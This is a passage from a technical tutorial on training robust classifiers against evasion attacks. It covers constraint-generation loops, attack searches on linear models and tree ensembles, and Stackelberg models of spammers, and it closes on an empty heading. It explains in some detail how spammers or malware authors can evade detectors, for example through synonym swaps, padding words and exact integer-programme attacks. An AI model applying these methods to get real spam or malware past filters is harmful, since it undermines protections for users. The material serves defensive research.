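Joachims and colleagues also restart their solver from the previous solution and solve the early master problems only roughly, since a rough solution is enough to find the next violated constraint. The objective value of a rough solution may be above the master problem's optimum, so a trainer should not report it as a lower bound. Many solvers also compute a dual value, which is safe to report because it is never above the optimum of a minimisation problem.

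Another way to save time is to drop old attacks from the pool. If the master problem is convex, removing a constraint that is slack at the current solution doesn't change the optimal value. But the attack may matter again after the weights change, and the oracle then has to find it again. When Mutapcic and Boyd limited the same test problem to 250 constraints, the loop still converged, but more slowly and erratically.

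### The same loop for parse trees

The loop has the same form as the one used to train structural support vector machines, which predict whole structures. In parsing, the model scores every possible tree, and training requires the correct tree to outscore each wrong one by a margin. All the wrong trees for a sentence share one slack.

Joachims and colleagues find the most violated constraint with what they call a separation oracle, which plays the role of the attack oracle. In parsing, it searches for the incorrect parse tree with the highest score after adding a bonus for how wrong the tree is. The prediction algorithm can often do this search. The candidate outputs vary in parsing while the input stays fixed, whereas in evasion the input varies and the label stays fixed. The argument for the two bounds is the same in both cases.

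Their main improvement was to replace the separate slacks with a single slack for the average loss over all the examples. In the spam setting, each round would then combine the worst attacks, one per message, into one constraint. If the worst losses on two messages were 1.1 and 0.4, the shared slack would have to be at least their average, 0.75, at the current weights.

The optimum is the same as before. A combined constraint is less informative because the master problem can no longer pair an attack found on the first message in one round with an attack found on the second message in another. But the pool grows by only one constraint per round, no matter how many messages there are. In practice, Joachims and colleagues needed fewer than a few hundred constraints, even with hundreds of thousands of examples and millions of features.

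Implementation also makes a large difference. Franc and Sonnenburg's *Optimized Cutting Plane Algorithm for Support Vector Machines* presents OCAS, a refined cutting-plane solver for ordinary linear classifiers. OCAS was up to 20 times faster than an earlier solver, SVMperf, and reached the same solution.

### Learning with invariances

Teo and colleagues brought harmless changes to the input, which they call invariances, into the structural framework. Examples are a slight rotation of a handwritten digit and a different spelling of a word in a spam message. In its simplest form, their loss for an input x with true label y is:

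max over changes s and labels y′ of [f(s(x), y′) − f(s(x), y) + Δ(y, y′, s)]

Here f(x, y) is the score the model gives label y, and Δ is the penalty for predicting y′ when the truth is y. With two labels and a penalty of 1 for any error, this is the hinge loss under the worst change, if the classifier's score is the malicious label's score minus the benign label's.

For a fixed change and label, the expression is linear in f. A maximum of linear functions is convex, so the loss is convex for any set of changes. The trainer needs only a procedure that finds the worst change in the set, not a formal description of the set.

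Δ can also depend on the change, which our setup so far does not allow. Teo and colleagues suggest penalizing errors less on badly overexposed images, because hardly anyone could label them. A spam trainer could likewise penalize errors less when an attack makes the message almost unreadable. Some such limit is necessary because enough small edits can change what a text means. Teo and colleagues give the example of turning "Viagra" into "diagram" with one substitution and one insertion.

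They tested the method on handwritten digits with 20 kinds of shift, rotation, scaling and shearing, and only 10 to 50 training images per digit. This list is short enough to try every change, so they could compare the loop's classifier with one trained on all the changed images at once. Both were much more accurate than a classifier trained only on the original images. The loop's classifier used about half as many support vectors (the examples that determine the solution) as the one trained on all the changed images.

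Teo and colleagues also give a second algorithm that works without a pool. It takes one example at a time, finds its worst change, adjusts the classifier slightly to reduce the loss, and discards the change. Each step takes little computation, and they prove a bound on how far the average loss can be from the best possible. But because there is no master problem to solve, the trainer no longer gets a lower bound from each round.

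Teo and colleagues trained spam filters on 4,000 emails and tested them on 7,500, using 206,908 features. They chose the attacker's limits using a separate collection of emails. A filter trained with the ordinary hinge loss classified 74.75% of the test emails correctly. Training against an attacker who could delete up to 14 words raised accuracy to 81.73%, and training against one who could change up to 10 word counts, multiplying each by a factor between 0.5 and 8, gave 83.71%. These gains are evidence that worst-case training can help on new mail, but they do not measure how well the filters would resist a spammer who adapts to them, because Teo and colleagues did not attack the finished filters.

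## Building the attack search and calling it each round

In the three-feature example, the attacker had only three possible deletions, so the oracle could try them all. For a real filter, the trainer has to write a search program, and the right one depends on the classifier and on how the attacker's changes interact.

### What goes in and what comes out

Each call gives the oracle the current classifier, one malicious message, the rules that define that message's attack set, and a time limit. The oracle should return a legal attack, its loss, and a status that records whether the search proved that this attack is the best. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) uses searches that end in an attack, a proof that no attack exists, or a timeout. A program that treats a timeout as "no attack" may stop the loop too early and make the classifier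 look stronger than it is.

If the pool contains an illegal attack, meaning a message that no attacker could send, the master problem's optimal value can rise above V* and so stop being a lower bound. Nothing in the loop would detect the error, so the oracle should check every attack against the rules before returning it.

The trainer also has to decide what the search optimises. A worst-case attacker wants the largest loss within a limit on changes, but many published searches minimise the change needed to get a message through. The table lists the main options, including a 2005 search by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, designed for attackers who can only test messages against the filter.

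| Search | Classifiers it suits | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the changes by their effect on the score | Linear, with equal costs | Exact |
| Lowd and Meek's search | Linear, with binary features | At most twice the lowest cost |
| Coordinate greedy with restarts | Any | None after a fixed number of restarts |
| Projected gradient ascent | Differentiable, with continuous features | None if the classifier is nonlinear |
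| Integer programme | Tree ensembles | Exact if the solver finishes |

### Lowd and Meek's search

Lowd and Meek's spammer wants to make as few changes as possible. Li and Vorobeychik, who use a generalised version, describe a search that starts from a legitimate message and moves it back towards the spam message:

1. List the features in which the current message differs from the spam message. Each one is a change that the spammer has to make.
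2. Undo these changes one at a time, keeping each reversal if the filter still labels the message benign.
3. Try swaps that make one new change and undo two old ones, again keeping those that leave the message benign.
4. Repeat until no reversal or swap works.

Take the spam filter from the first section and the message containing "free" and "winner", which scores 2.0. Suppose the search starts from a legitimate message containing "agenda" and "regards":

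| Step tried | Words in the message | Score | Kept? | Changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | agenda, regards | −2.1 | – | 4 |
| Put back "free" | free, agenda, regards | −0.6 | yes | 3 |
| Put back "winner" | free, winner, agenda, regards | 0.4 | no | 3 |
| Remove "agenda" | free, regards | 0.3 | no | 3 |
| Remove "regards" | free, agenda | 0.1 | no | 3 |
| Add "meeting", remove "agenda" and "regards" | free, meeting | −0.2 | yes | 2 |

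The spammer now has to delete "winner" and add "meeting". No single change lowers the score by more than 1.5, so the spammer needs at least two. Without the swap, the search would have stopped at three changes.

On a linear filter where every change costs the same, the search never ends with more than twice the minimum number of changes. Suppose it did, and set aside the changes that its attack shares with the cheapest attack. We can match each remaining change in the cheapest attack with two from the search's attack, which leaves at least one of the search's changes unmatched. That change must lower the score by more than the margin by which the search's attack gets past the filter, or the search would have undone it. Since the cheapest attack also gets past the filter, its remaining changes must together lower the score by more than all the matched pairs do. At least one of them must then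 lower the score by more than its own pair does, and the search would have replaced the pair with that change.

Li and Vorobeychik state the same factor of two for weighted costs, but a search limited to these moves can do much worse when costs are unequal. If its attack uses a word that costs 100, and two words that cost 1 each would together lower the score just as much, no reversal or swap can replace the expensive word with the two cheaper ones.

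The guarantee can settle whether an attacker has an attack within a set limit. Suppose all changes count equally and the attacker can make at most five. If the search finds an attack with four changes, that attack is within the limit. If it finds one with 11, no attack is within the limit, because the smallest possible attack needs at least six changes. A result between six and ten doesn't settle the question.

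A trainer knows the weights, so for a linear filter with equal costs it can simply choose the changes that lower the score most, as with the deletions in the second section. With unequal costs, finding the lowest-cost evasion is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Lowd and Meek's search remains useful because it needs only the filter's labels. Li and Vorobeychik point out that it also runs on nonlinear classifiers, but without the guarantee.

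However, the search has the wrong objective for a worst-case attacker, who maximises the hinge loss. Its final message scores −0.2, which gives a loss of 1.2. Deleting "free" and adding "meeting" also takes two changes, but lowers the score to −0.7 and raises the loss to 1.7.

### Changing one feature at a time

Coordinate greedy search can attack any classifier that returns a score. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) uses it to minimise Q(x′) = f(x′) + c(x′, x), the score of the changed message plus the cost of changing it. The search picks a feature at random, tries every value the feature can take, and keeps the one that lowers Q most. It repeats this until the improvement is negligible. If the classifier still labels the result malicious, the search returns the original message. To model a worst-case attacker, the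 trainer can drop the cost term and forbid any step that leaves the attack set.

If the filter is linear and the cost is a sum over binary features, each feature's best value doesn't depend on the others, so one pass over all the features finds the optimum. With other classifiers, the search can stop before it reaches the optimum. Suppose a filter lowers a message's score only when six particular words all appear. Adding any one of them to a spam message that contains none raises the cost but doesn't lower the score, so the search stops without changing the message.

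Li and colleagues therefore run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result. In the six-word example, a random start can lead to the attack only if it contains at least five of the words. If each word is present with probability one half, that happens about 11% of the time, so 40 restarts would probably include a few such starts. If the filter required 20 words, the chance would be about 1 in 50,000. In Li and colleagues' tests, the probability of a suboptimal result fell quickly as they added restarts, for both binary and continuous features. These results apply to the classifiers they tested, so a trainer should repeat the measurement on small cases where an exact search is possible.

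### Following the gradient

When the classifier is differentiable and its features are continuous, the search can use the gradient to change all the features at once. Projected gradient ascent computes how the loss changes with each feature, moves the input a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, and then projects it back to the nearest point in the attack set. For a box, projection clips each feature to its permitted range. The search repeats these steps and returns the input with the highest loss it found.

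An attack search that follows the gradient of the hinge loss can get stuck. At a score of 2.0 the loss is zero and stays zero under any small change, so its gradient is also zero and the search never moves. Lowering the score directly avoids this. In the continuous version of the spam filter, where each feature can move by up to 0.3, steps of 0.1 per feature take the score from 2.0 to 1.47, 0.94 and finally 0.41, which matches the closed formula in the second section.

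A linear score has the same gradient everywhere, so this search reaches the optimum. With a neural network, the gradient changes from point to point, and the result depends on the starting point and the step size. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compares gradient attacks on a neural network that detects phishing web addresses. Before any attack, the network correctly classified 93.6% of the phishing examples. An earlier attack, which shrank its steps on a fixed schedule, reduced this only to 91.9%, while the paper's own version reduced it to 10.9%.

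Their search starts with large steps and halves them at checkpoints if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. Each step also carries over part of the previous one. The search runs once from the original input and once from a random point in the permitted region. If the loop had used the earlier attack as its oracle, it might have stopped almost immediately and made the classifier appear robust.

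Gradients don't help with decision trees because they are zero almost everywhere. A tree's output jumps when a feature crosses a threshold and is otherwise constant.

### Exact attacks on tree ensembles

A tree ensemble, such as a random forest or a set of boosted trees, adds up the outputs of many decision trees. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) writes the attack on an ensemble as a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

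Their method is easiest to follow on their own toy example, with the signs reversed so that a positive score means malicious. A single tree uses two features, a and b:

- if a is below 1, the score is 2
- if a is at least 1 but below 2, the score is −1
- if a is at least 2 and b is below 1, the score is 1
- if a is at least 2 and b is at least 1, the score is −2.

Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ equal 1 when a < 1, a < 2 and b < 1 respectively, and 0 otherwise. Let l₁ to l₄ equal 1 for the leaf that the input reaches and 0 for the rest, in the order above. The malicious input has a = 0 and b = 3, so it scores 2. To find the evasion that changes the fewest features, the solver works on this problem:

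minimise 1 − p₁ + p₃

subject to:

- p₁ ≤ p₂ (anything below 1 is also below 2)
- l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1 (the input reaches exactly one leaf)
- l₁ + l₂ = p₂, l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂ and l₃ ≤ p₃ ≤ 1 − l₄ (the leaf matches the answers)
- 2l₁ − l₂ + l₃ − 2l₄ ≤ 0 (the tree labels the input benign).

The objective counts changes, because p₁ falls to 0 if the attacker raises a to 1 or more, and p₃ rises to 1 if the attacker lowers b below 1. One change is enough, and the solver may return a = 1, which gives a score of −1 and a hinge loss of 2.

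To model a worst-case attacker, the trainer swaps the last constraint and the objective, minimising 2l₁ − l₂ + l₃ − 2l₄ subject to 1 − p₁ + p₃ ≤ 1. The solver then has to raise a to 2, which gives a score of −2 and a loss of 3. With many trees, each tree has its own leaf variables, all the trees share the threshold variables, and the total score is the sum over all the leaves.

If the solver finishes, its answer is exact. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out that an "infeasible" result in the evasion problem means no adversarial example exists. But Kantchelian and colleagues prove that deciding whether any input evades an ensemble is NP-complete, so the solver may take far too long on some ensembles.

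They also built a faster greedy search, which repeatedly makes the single-feature change that lowers the score most, until the input evades the classifier or the budget runs out. Scoring every possible change separately would be slow, so the program goes through each tree once and follows every branch the input could reach with at most one feature changed. For each leaf it reaches, it records the changed feature, the range of values that leads there and the leaf's score. It then adds up these scores across the trees to find the best single change.

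### What happened when they trained on the attacks

Kantchelian and colleagues trained their models on 11,876 images of 784 pixels each to distinguish handwritten twos from sixes. Boosted trees misclassified only 0.25% of the test images, but they and random forests were the easiest models to evade under all four distance measures tested.

They then hardened the boosted trees. Boosting adds one tree at a time, and before each new tree the greedy search changed up to 28 pixels in every training image to push its score as far as possible towards the wrong label. They trained the new tree on the original images and these attacks. Across 1,000 rounds, the model trained on more than 11 million attacks but never on more than 24,000 images at once, because each round's attacks replaced the previous round's. The earlier trees stayed in the ensemble, so the model kept some of what it had learned from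 the discarded attacks. However, no constraint forced it to keep resisting them.

The hardened model's test error was 0.20%, although Kantchelian and colleagues chose each model's settings by its error on the same test images. The hardened model was harder to evade by changing a few pixels than any other model they tested. But the exact solver hadn't finished after a day, so they used the best attack it found within an hour. The true minimum number of changes could be lower than they reported.

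The hardened model was considerably weaker than the original against attackers who make small changes to many pixels. Training had protected it only against attacks in the assumed set. The trainer should therefore also test the finished classifier with searches that use other measures of distance.

### Keeping the attacks legal

So far, the attacker could change each feature separately. In many datasets the features depend on one another, and a search that ignores this mostly finds inputs that cannot exist. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) tested standard attacks on network-intrusion and phishing data and found that up to 82% of the resulting inputs broke the rules of the domain. For example, UDP traffic cannot carry TCP flags. Enforcing the rules raised a model's accuracy under attack by as much as 34%.

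Simonetto and colleagues sort the rules for tabular data into four types: features that the attacker cannot change, upper and lower limits, data types such as whole numbers or categories, and relations between features. How to enforce these rules depends on the search.

An integer programme can include many of the rules for legal inputs as constraints. For example, if a category has K possible values, exactly one of its K binary features must be on. If pᵢ is 1 when feature i is off and 0 when it is on, the constraint is p₁ + … + p_K = K − 1. The solver then searches only legal inputs, and its proof of optimality still holds.

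A greedy search can reject illegal steps, but this may leave it unable to move. Switching categories means turning one feature off and another on, and either change alone is illegal. The search should treat the K features that encode the category as one feature with K values.

A gradient search needs a penalty that measures how far an input is from being legal. Simonetto and colleagues give an example from credit scoring, where a loan must run for 36 or 60 months and the number of open accounts cannot exceed the total number of accounts. The penalty is:

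min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open − total)

An input with a term of 40 months, 12 open accounts and 10 accounts in total has a penalty of 6, with 4 from the term and 2 from the accounts. The search maximises the loss minus the penalty. A repair step also recalculates any feature that the rules define in terms of others, because gradient steps rarely satisfy an equation exactly. Some results may still be illegal, so the final check is necessary.

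If nobody has written the rules down, the trainer can try to learn them from data. Sheatsley and colleagues start with every possible rule of a certain form and delete each one that some real example breaks. They then run an ordinary attack and use a logic solver to adjust the result until it satisfies the remaining rules or exceeds the attacker's budget. A small dataset can leave false rules in place. If the data contain only two examples, one with two features both on and the other with both off, the method keeps the rule that those features always have the same value. The attack set then excludes attacks that turn on only one of them, even if a real attacker could carry them out.

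Malware is harder, because a list of features has to correspond to a file that still runs and does harm. One option is to allow only additions that the program never executes, such as unused text. This keeps impossible files out of the pool but ignores attackers who can rewrite the code. Alternatively, the search can edit the file itself, run each edited version in an isolated environment, and extract the features again. This is slow and provides no gradient, so it suits trial-and-error methods. Kantchelian and colleagues mention a genetic algorithm by Xu and colleagues (2016) for finding malicious PDF files that evade detection. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, combines and mutates them, and retains the best.

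### Cheap searches first

In most rounds, a quick search is enough as long as it keeps finding violations, because any attack that exceeds the message's slack tightens the master problem, even if it isn't the worst attack on that message. The trainer needs the exact search for messages where the quick one fails, and to get a valid upper bound.

Simonetto and colleagues combine their gradient search with a slower genetic one, which they run only on inputs where the gradient search fails. On the phishing detector described above, the genetic search alone took 75 seconds and left 18.2% of the examples correctly classified. The combination took 17 seconds and left 8.9%.

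The results on their botnet data show that the quick gradient search can miss attacks. On this dataset, which has 360 linear rules, it found no successful attack on any of five models, but the genetic search brought one of them from 96.1% to zero. Two others held up better at first, one at 94.0%, but both fell to zero when Simonetto and colleagues raised the number of search iterations to 1,000.

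Cascioli and colleagues speed up the search on tree ensembles by using earlier attacks to guide later ones. They noticed that successful attacks on a given ensemble tend to change the same small set of features. Their method counts which features the first few hundred attacks change, fixes the values of all the others, and removes every branch that the input can no longer reach. An attack on the reduced ensemble also works on the full one. If the search finds none, the method searches the full ensemble, since an attack may require changing one of the fixed features.

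On average, the selected set contained 19% of the features, and the reduced search missed 6.4% of the attacks the full search could find. With the exact integer programme on boosted trees, the combined method was 1.6 to 5.5 times as fast as the full search alone.

Cascioli and colleagues prove that the combined method finds an attack whenever the full search can. But this attack may not be the worst one, because a more damaging attack may use features that the reduced search held fixed. The trainer can use the combined method to fill the pool but must run the full search on every message to compute the upper bound. The classifier changes each round, so the trainer should update the feature counts as the loop goes on.

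### Choosing what to add to the pool

A search with restarts often finds several different attacks on the same message. Adding every attack that exceeds the slack can save rounds, as in the three-feature example, but it makes the master problem larger. A reasonable compromise is to add the worst attack and a few others that change different features.

The trainer can also share attacks between messages. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, keep one pool of attacks for all attackers and a table that marks which attacks are within each attacker's budget. With a worst-case attacker, a shared attack is valid for a message only if it belongs to that message's attack set. Sharing the change is often easier than sharing the finished message. If adding "meeting" and "agenda" works on one spam message, the trainer can try adding them to the others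 before running any search.

Sharing every attack across all messages would make the master problem too large. With 500 messages and one new attack on each per round, the separate pools hold 5,000 attacks after ten rounds, and applying each attack to every message would produce 2.5 million constraints. The trainer should therefore score the shared attacks on each message and add only those whose score exceeds that message's slack.

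Duplicate attacks need little attention in constraint generation, because the violation test rejects them. If a duplicate passes the test, the solver has not solved the master problem accurately enough. With continuous features, the search may return many nearly identical attacks, but the tolerance on violations keeps most of them out. In retraining, each copy counts as another example, so the program must check for duplicates explicitly. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen add an attack only if it isn't already among those found for the same message.

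Clustering similar malicious messages reduces the number of calls to the attack search. Li and Vorobeychik used the mean of each cluster as a representative attacker to keep a large integer programme manageable. They found that 80 to 100 clusters gave near-optimal performance with much less running time. Their training sets from the Enron email collection each contained about 1,600 spam messages, so using 100 clusters would cut the number of searches per round to about one sixteenth. Li and colleagues found that clustering also saved time in retraining, with little effect on classification performance.

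The mean of several binary messages usually contains fractions, so no one could send it. If cluster representatives replace the original messages in the master problem, the two bounds no longer apply to the original training set. A safer approach is to keep every message in the master problem and use clusters only to guide the search. The trainer picks one real message from each cluster, searches for an attack on it, and tries the same change on the other messages in the cluster. Every attack in the pool is then legal for its own message, so the lower bound remains valid.

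## Attackers with aims of their own

The two bounds depend on an attacker who wants to hurt the classifier as much as possible. A spammer instead wants to get mail delivered without spoiling the message. Li and Vorobeychik adapted the loop to such attackers in 2014 and extended the work in 2018. They call their version the Stackelberg game multi-adversary model, or SMA. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the others respond. Here the trainer commits first, and the others are spammers, one for each malicious message.

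The loop is the same, but the master problem is harder because it has to account for the attack each spammer would choose, rather than cover the largest loss in the pool. That choice depends on the filter, which is itself what the master problem is solved to find. This is a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation problem appears among the constraints of another.

### Two kinds of spammer

Li and Vorobeychik model two attackers. One, the least-cost spammer, looks for the lowest-cost change that gets a message past the filter, and sends the original message if that change costs more than a fixed budget. The budget marks the point where the message has changed too much to serve its purpose. A reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS asked where that point lies, and Li and Vorobeychik replied that measuring how response rates depend on an email's content was still an open question.

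The balancing spammer weighs evasion against cost by minimising:

min(0, f(x′)) + c(x′, x)

As before, c is the cost of the changes. The first term rewards the attacker for a score below zero but not for lowering a score that stays positive, because the filter would still block the message.

The two spammers can respond differently to the same filter. In the example from the first section, suppose the spammer can only add words, and each word costs either 0.2 or 0.3:

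| Words added | Score | Balancing total at 0.2 per word | Balancing total at 0.3 per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| meeting | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| meeting, agenda | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| meeting, agenda, regards | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

The least-cost spammer adds two words whether the cost per word is 0.2 or 0.3, if the budget allows. The balancing spammer adds all three words at 0.2, but at 0.3 it does better by leaving the message unchanged.

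The balancing objective is not convex, so Li and Vorobeychik instead minimise f(x′) + c(x′, x), which coordinate greedy search used in the previous section. They prove that this substitute gives the right optimal value whenever the spammer's best choice is to evade. It can give the wrong answer when the best choice is to do nothing. At 0.3 per word, for example, the substitute is 2.0 for the original message and 0.1 for the version with three extra words. The search therefore returns the padded message, which gets past the filter, even though the spammer would do better to leave the original unchanged. Accepting an attack only if its score plus its cost is below zero fixes this.

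### Swapping one word for another

The usual cost function adds up the changes, possibly with a different price aᵢ for each feature:

c(x′, x) = Σᵢ aᵢ|x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

At a price of 1 per feature, replacing "free" with "complimentary" costs 2, one for the deletion and one for the addition. But the message still makes the same offer, so the spammer has lost almost nothing. Li and Vorobeychik call such a swap feature cross-substitution. They give each feature i a class Fᵢ of features that can stand in for it, such as synonyms ("money" and "cash") or misspellings that differ by a letter or two. The new cost is:

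c(x′, x) = Σ over changed features i of [min over changed features j in Fᵢ of aᵢ|x′ⱼ − xᵢ|]

When "complimentary" replaces "free", the new word's value in the changed message equals the old word's value in the original, so the difference is zero and the swap carries no penalty. Adding "complimentary" to a message that contained neither word still carries a penalty of 1. The same idea applies outside text. On a Unix system, for example, a malicious script can copy a file with cp or cat, and a detector that has learned only one of these commands is easy to evade.

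Substitution makes it risky to leave words out of the vocabulary. Trainers often keep only the most informative words to avoid overfitting. If "free" is in the vocabulary with a weight of 1.5 and "complimentary" is not, replacing "free" with "complimentary" lowers the score by 1.5 without penalty to the attacker. Li and Vorobeychik tested this by training four kinds of classifier on Enron email with between 5 and 1,000 words. They concluded that a filter under attack usually needs more words than ordinary validation suggests.

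The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. One of the NeurIPS reviewers saw no shift in most of the same graphs. Li and Vorobeychik answered that the error curves are often flat over a wide range, and that they had marked the smallest number of words that reached the minimum error. The size of the shift therefore depends partly on that rule, but the danger of leaving out a substitute does not depend on it.

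A simple defence is to give the filter one feature per class, set to 1 if any word in the class appears. Swaps within a class then leave the score unchanged. However, the filter can no longer learn that one synonym is more common in spam than another.

### A loss that jumps

Suppose the least-cost spammer can add at most two words. At the original weights, the spammer adds "meeting" and "agenda", which gives the message a score of −0.1 and a hinge loss of 1.1. If the trainer raises the weight of "agenda" from −0.9 to −0.8, the padded message scores exactly 0, still gets through and has a loss of 1. At a weight of −0.79, it scores 0.01 and the filter blocks it. No other pair of added words gets the message through, so the spammer sends the original, which scores 2.0 and has no loss.

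The loss therefore falls from 1 to 0 at a single value of the weight. A worst-case attacker would send the padded message anyway, for a loss of 0.99. To bring that loss to zero, the trainer would have to raise the combined weight of "meeting" and "agenda" from −2.1 to −1.0. Against the least-cost spammer, a combined weight above −2.0 is enough, so the filter can treat legitimate mail about meetings much more leniently. But the margin is thin, and a spammer willing to add a third word would still get through.

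Linear and quadratic programmes cannot represent such a jump, so the master problem needs yes-or-no variables. SMA uses a mixed-integer linear programme, as the exact attack on tree ensembles does, but its unknowns include the filter's weights.

### The master problem, line by line

In Li and Vorobeychik's programmes, a positive score means benign, but in the surrounding text it means malicious, so implementing SMA requires flipping the signs in one of them. In the version below, a positive score always means malicious, and the constant b is the weight of an extra word that every message contains.

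The trainer first builds an attack matrix T with one column per attack in the pool. Column Tₐ has a 1 for each word that attack a contains. All spammers share the pool, and cₐᵢ is the cost of attack a to spammer i. The trainer can calculate these costs before solving, because they don't depend on the filter.

The main decision variables are the weights w and two sets of yes-or-no variables. rₐ is 1 if the filter lets attack a through, and zₐᵢ is 1 if spammer i chooses attack a. For the least-cost spammer, the programme is:

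minimise Σ over benign i of max(0, 1 + w·xᵢ) + Σ over malicious i of max(0, 1 − eᵢ) + δ‖w‖₁

subject to:

1. Σₐ zₐᵢ = 1 for every spammer i. Each spammer chooses one attack.
2. (1 − 2rₐ)w·Tₐ ≥ 0 for every attack a. If the score is positive, rₐ has to be 0, and if it is negative, rₐ has to be 1.
3. Σₐ zₐᵢcₐᵢ ≤ cₖᵢ + M(1 − rₖ) for every spammer i and attack k. The chosen attack costs no more than any attack that gets through.
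4. eᵢ = Σₐ zₐᵢ(w·sₐᵢ) for every spammer i. The message sent, sₐᵢ, is Tₐ if attack a is within the budget and the original xᵢ if it is not, so eᵢ is the score of the message that the filter receives.

M is a very large number. In line 3, if the filter blocks attack k, then rₖ is 0 and M makes the right-hand side so large that the constraint has no effect. The best-response rule therefore compares the spammer's choice only with attacks that get past the filter.

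Lines 2 and 4 multiply a yes-or-no variable by a weight, which a linear programme does not allow. SMA replaces each product zₐᵢwⱼ with a new variable mₐᵢⱼ and four inequalities:

−Mzₐᵢ ≤ mₐᵢⱼ ≤ Mzₐᵢ

wⱼ − M(1 − zₐᵢ) ≤ mₐᵢⱼ ≤ wⱼ + M(1 − zₐᵢ)

The first pair makes mₐᵢⱼ zero when zₐᵢ is 0, and the second makes it equal to wⱼ when zₐᵢ is 1. The products in line 2 can be handled the same way, but −Mrₐ ≤ w·Tₐ ≤ M(1 − rₐ) is a simpler form with the same meaning and needs no new variables. A score of exactly zero satisfies line 2 with rₐ at either value, so the solver could treat a successful attack as blocked. Requiring a small positive score whenever rₐ is 0 prevents this.

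For the balancing spammer, the best-response rule compares score plus cost:

Σₐ zₐᵢ(w·Tₐ + cₐᵢ) ≤ w·Tₖ + cₖᵢ

The products are the same as before, and the programme no longer needs rₐ.

### A missing constraint

The printed programme for the least-cost spammer has a gap, which the spam example makes visible. Suppose the pool contains three attacks on the message with "free" and "winner", and the spammer has a budget of 3:

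| Attack | Words added | Cost | Score | r | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | regards | 1 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | meeting, agenda | 2 | −0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | meeting, agenda, regards | 3 | −0.8 | 1 | 1.8 |

The best-response rule limits the chosen attack's cost to 2, which correctly excludes attack 3 but permits attack 1, which has a lower cost because it doesn't work. The solver minimises the trainer's loss, so it selects attack 1 and counts a loss of 0 instead of 1.1. Such failed attacks are common because an attack that got past one filter stays in the pool after the next filter is trained to block it.

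Adding the constraint zₐᵢ ≤ rₐ makes the spammer choose an attack that gets through, but if the filter blocks everything in the pool, the spammer has nothing to choose. The trainer can solve this by making "send the original message" an option that is always available, with a nominal cost just above the budget, so that the spammer takes it only if no working attack in the pool is within the budget. The unchanged message should also be in the pool as an ordinary attack with zero cost, in case the filter lets it through. Li and Vorobeychik may have handled this in their code, but someone working from the printed constraints would train against a spammer who is too easily defeated.

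### Why the programme grows so quickly

If the programme includes every possible attack, it has on the order of m·2ⁿ constraints for m malicious messages and n features, as Li and Vorobeychik told the NeurIPS reviewers. That is about 1.7 trillion constraints for 1,600 messages and 30 words. SMA shrinks the problem by clustering the messages into about 100 representative spammers and generating attacks as needed, starting from a random pool.

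Even the reduced programme is large. With 100 representative spammers, 500 attacks and 30 words, it has 50,000 selection variables, 1.5 million products and 6 million inequalities to define them. The inequalities are also weak. Solvers begin by letting yes-or-no variables take fractional values, and if zₐᵢ is one half, mₐᵢⱼ can be almost anything between −M/2 and M/2. The solver can then give every spammer's message a falsely high score, so its solution is a poor guide to the true one until it has fixed many of the variables one by one.

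The products in line 4 are in fact avoidable. Because the trainer is minimising the loss, a slack ξᵢ with one constraint per spammer and attack does the same job:

ξᵢ ≥ 1 − w·sₐᵢ − M(1 − zₐᵢ)

For the least-cost spammer, this replaces the 1.5 million products with 50,000 constraints. The programme is smaller but still contains M, so its fractional solutions are not much more informative.

### What the experiments measured

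In 2014, Li and Vorobeychik tested SMA on three datasets with five-fold cross-validation, which repeats the experiment with different parts of the data held out for testing:

| Dataset | Training examples | Test examples | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email | 3,172 | 2,000 | half spam |
| Ling-spam | 1,158 | 289 | five legitimate messages per spam message |
| UCI internet advertisements | 476 | 119 | four advertisements per other item |

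They replaced each malicious test example with the version an attacker would send against the trained filter. This attacker could only test messages against the filter, with either a cost budget of 5 and a query budget of 5, or a cost budget of 20 and a query budget of 10.

The baselines were an ordinary support vector machine and two versions of the Stackelberg prediction game, which Brückner and Scheffer published in 2011. The game also models an attacker with a separate objective, but it requires features that can take any value and strongly restricts the loss and the attacker's costs. SMA had a lower error rate than all three baselines on every dataset. The simple defence of using one feature per word class often beat both versions of the game on Enron, but did relatively poorly on Ling-spam, where even the support vector machine had a fairly low error rate.

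SMA had an advantage in this comparison because the test attackers behaved as it assumes they will. The prediction game assumes a different kind of attacker, and the support vector machine doesn't model one at all. The results therefore show the benefit of modelling the attacker correctly, but are weaker evidence of what happens when the model is wrong. The query budgets were also small, and a spammer who can send thousands of test messages would be harder to defend against.

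The 2018 tests used the least-cost spammer, who now knew the filter's weights. Li and Vorobeychik added a support vector machine with a penalty on its largest absolute weight. In the second section's formulas, this penalty corresponds to a limit on the total change to an input, so this machine is a fairer baseline than the ordinary one. SMA still did clearly better. The formula for this penalty assumes continuous features and a worst-case attacker, and neither assumption held in the test.

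In the 2014 experiments, SMA also adapted to stronger attackers by giving nonzero weights to more words as the query budget rose. The penalty δ‖w‖₁ favours short vocabularies, while the predicted attacks favoured longer ones, so solving the programme balanced overfitting against evasion without a separate step for choosing words.

Problem size remains the main obstacle. Li and colleagues wrote in 2016 that SMA can solve only instances with 10 to 30 features, although the 2014 paper had presented clustering and constraint generation as enough to reach realistic problems. That limit is far too low for a filter with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. On Enron with 30 words, retraining did nearly as well as SMA and ran much faster.

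### Stopping at the wrong classifier

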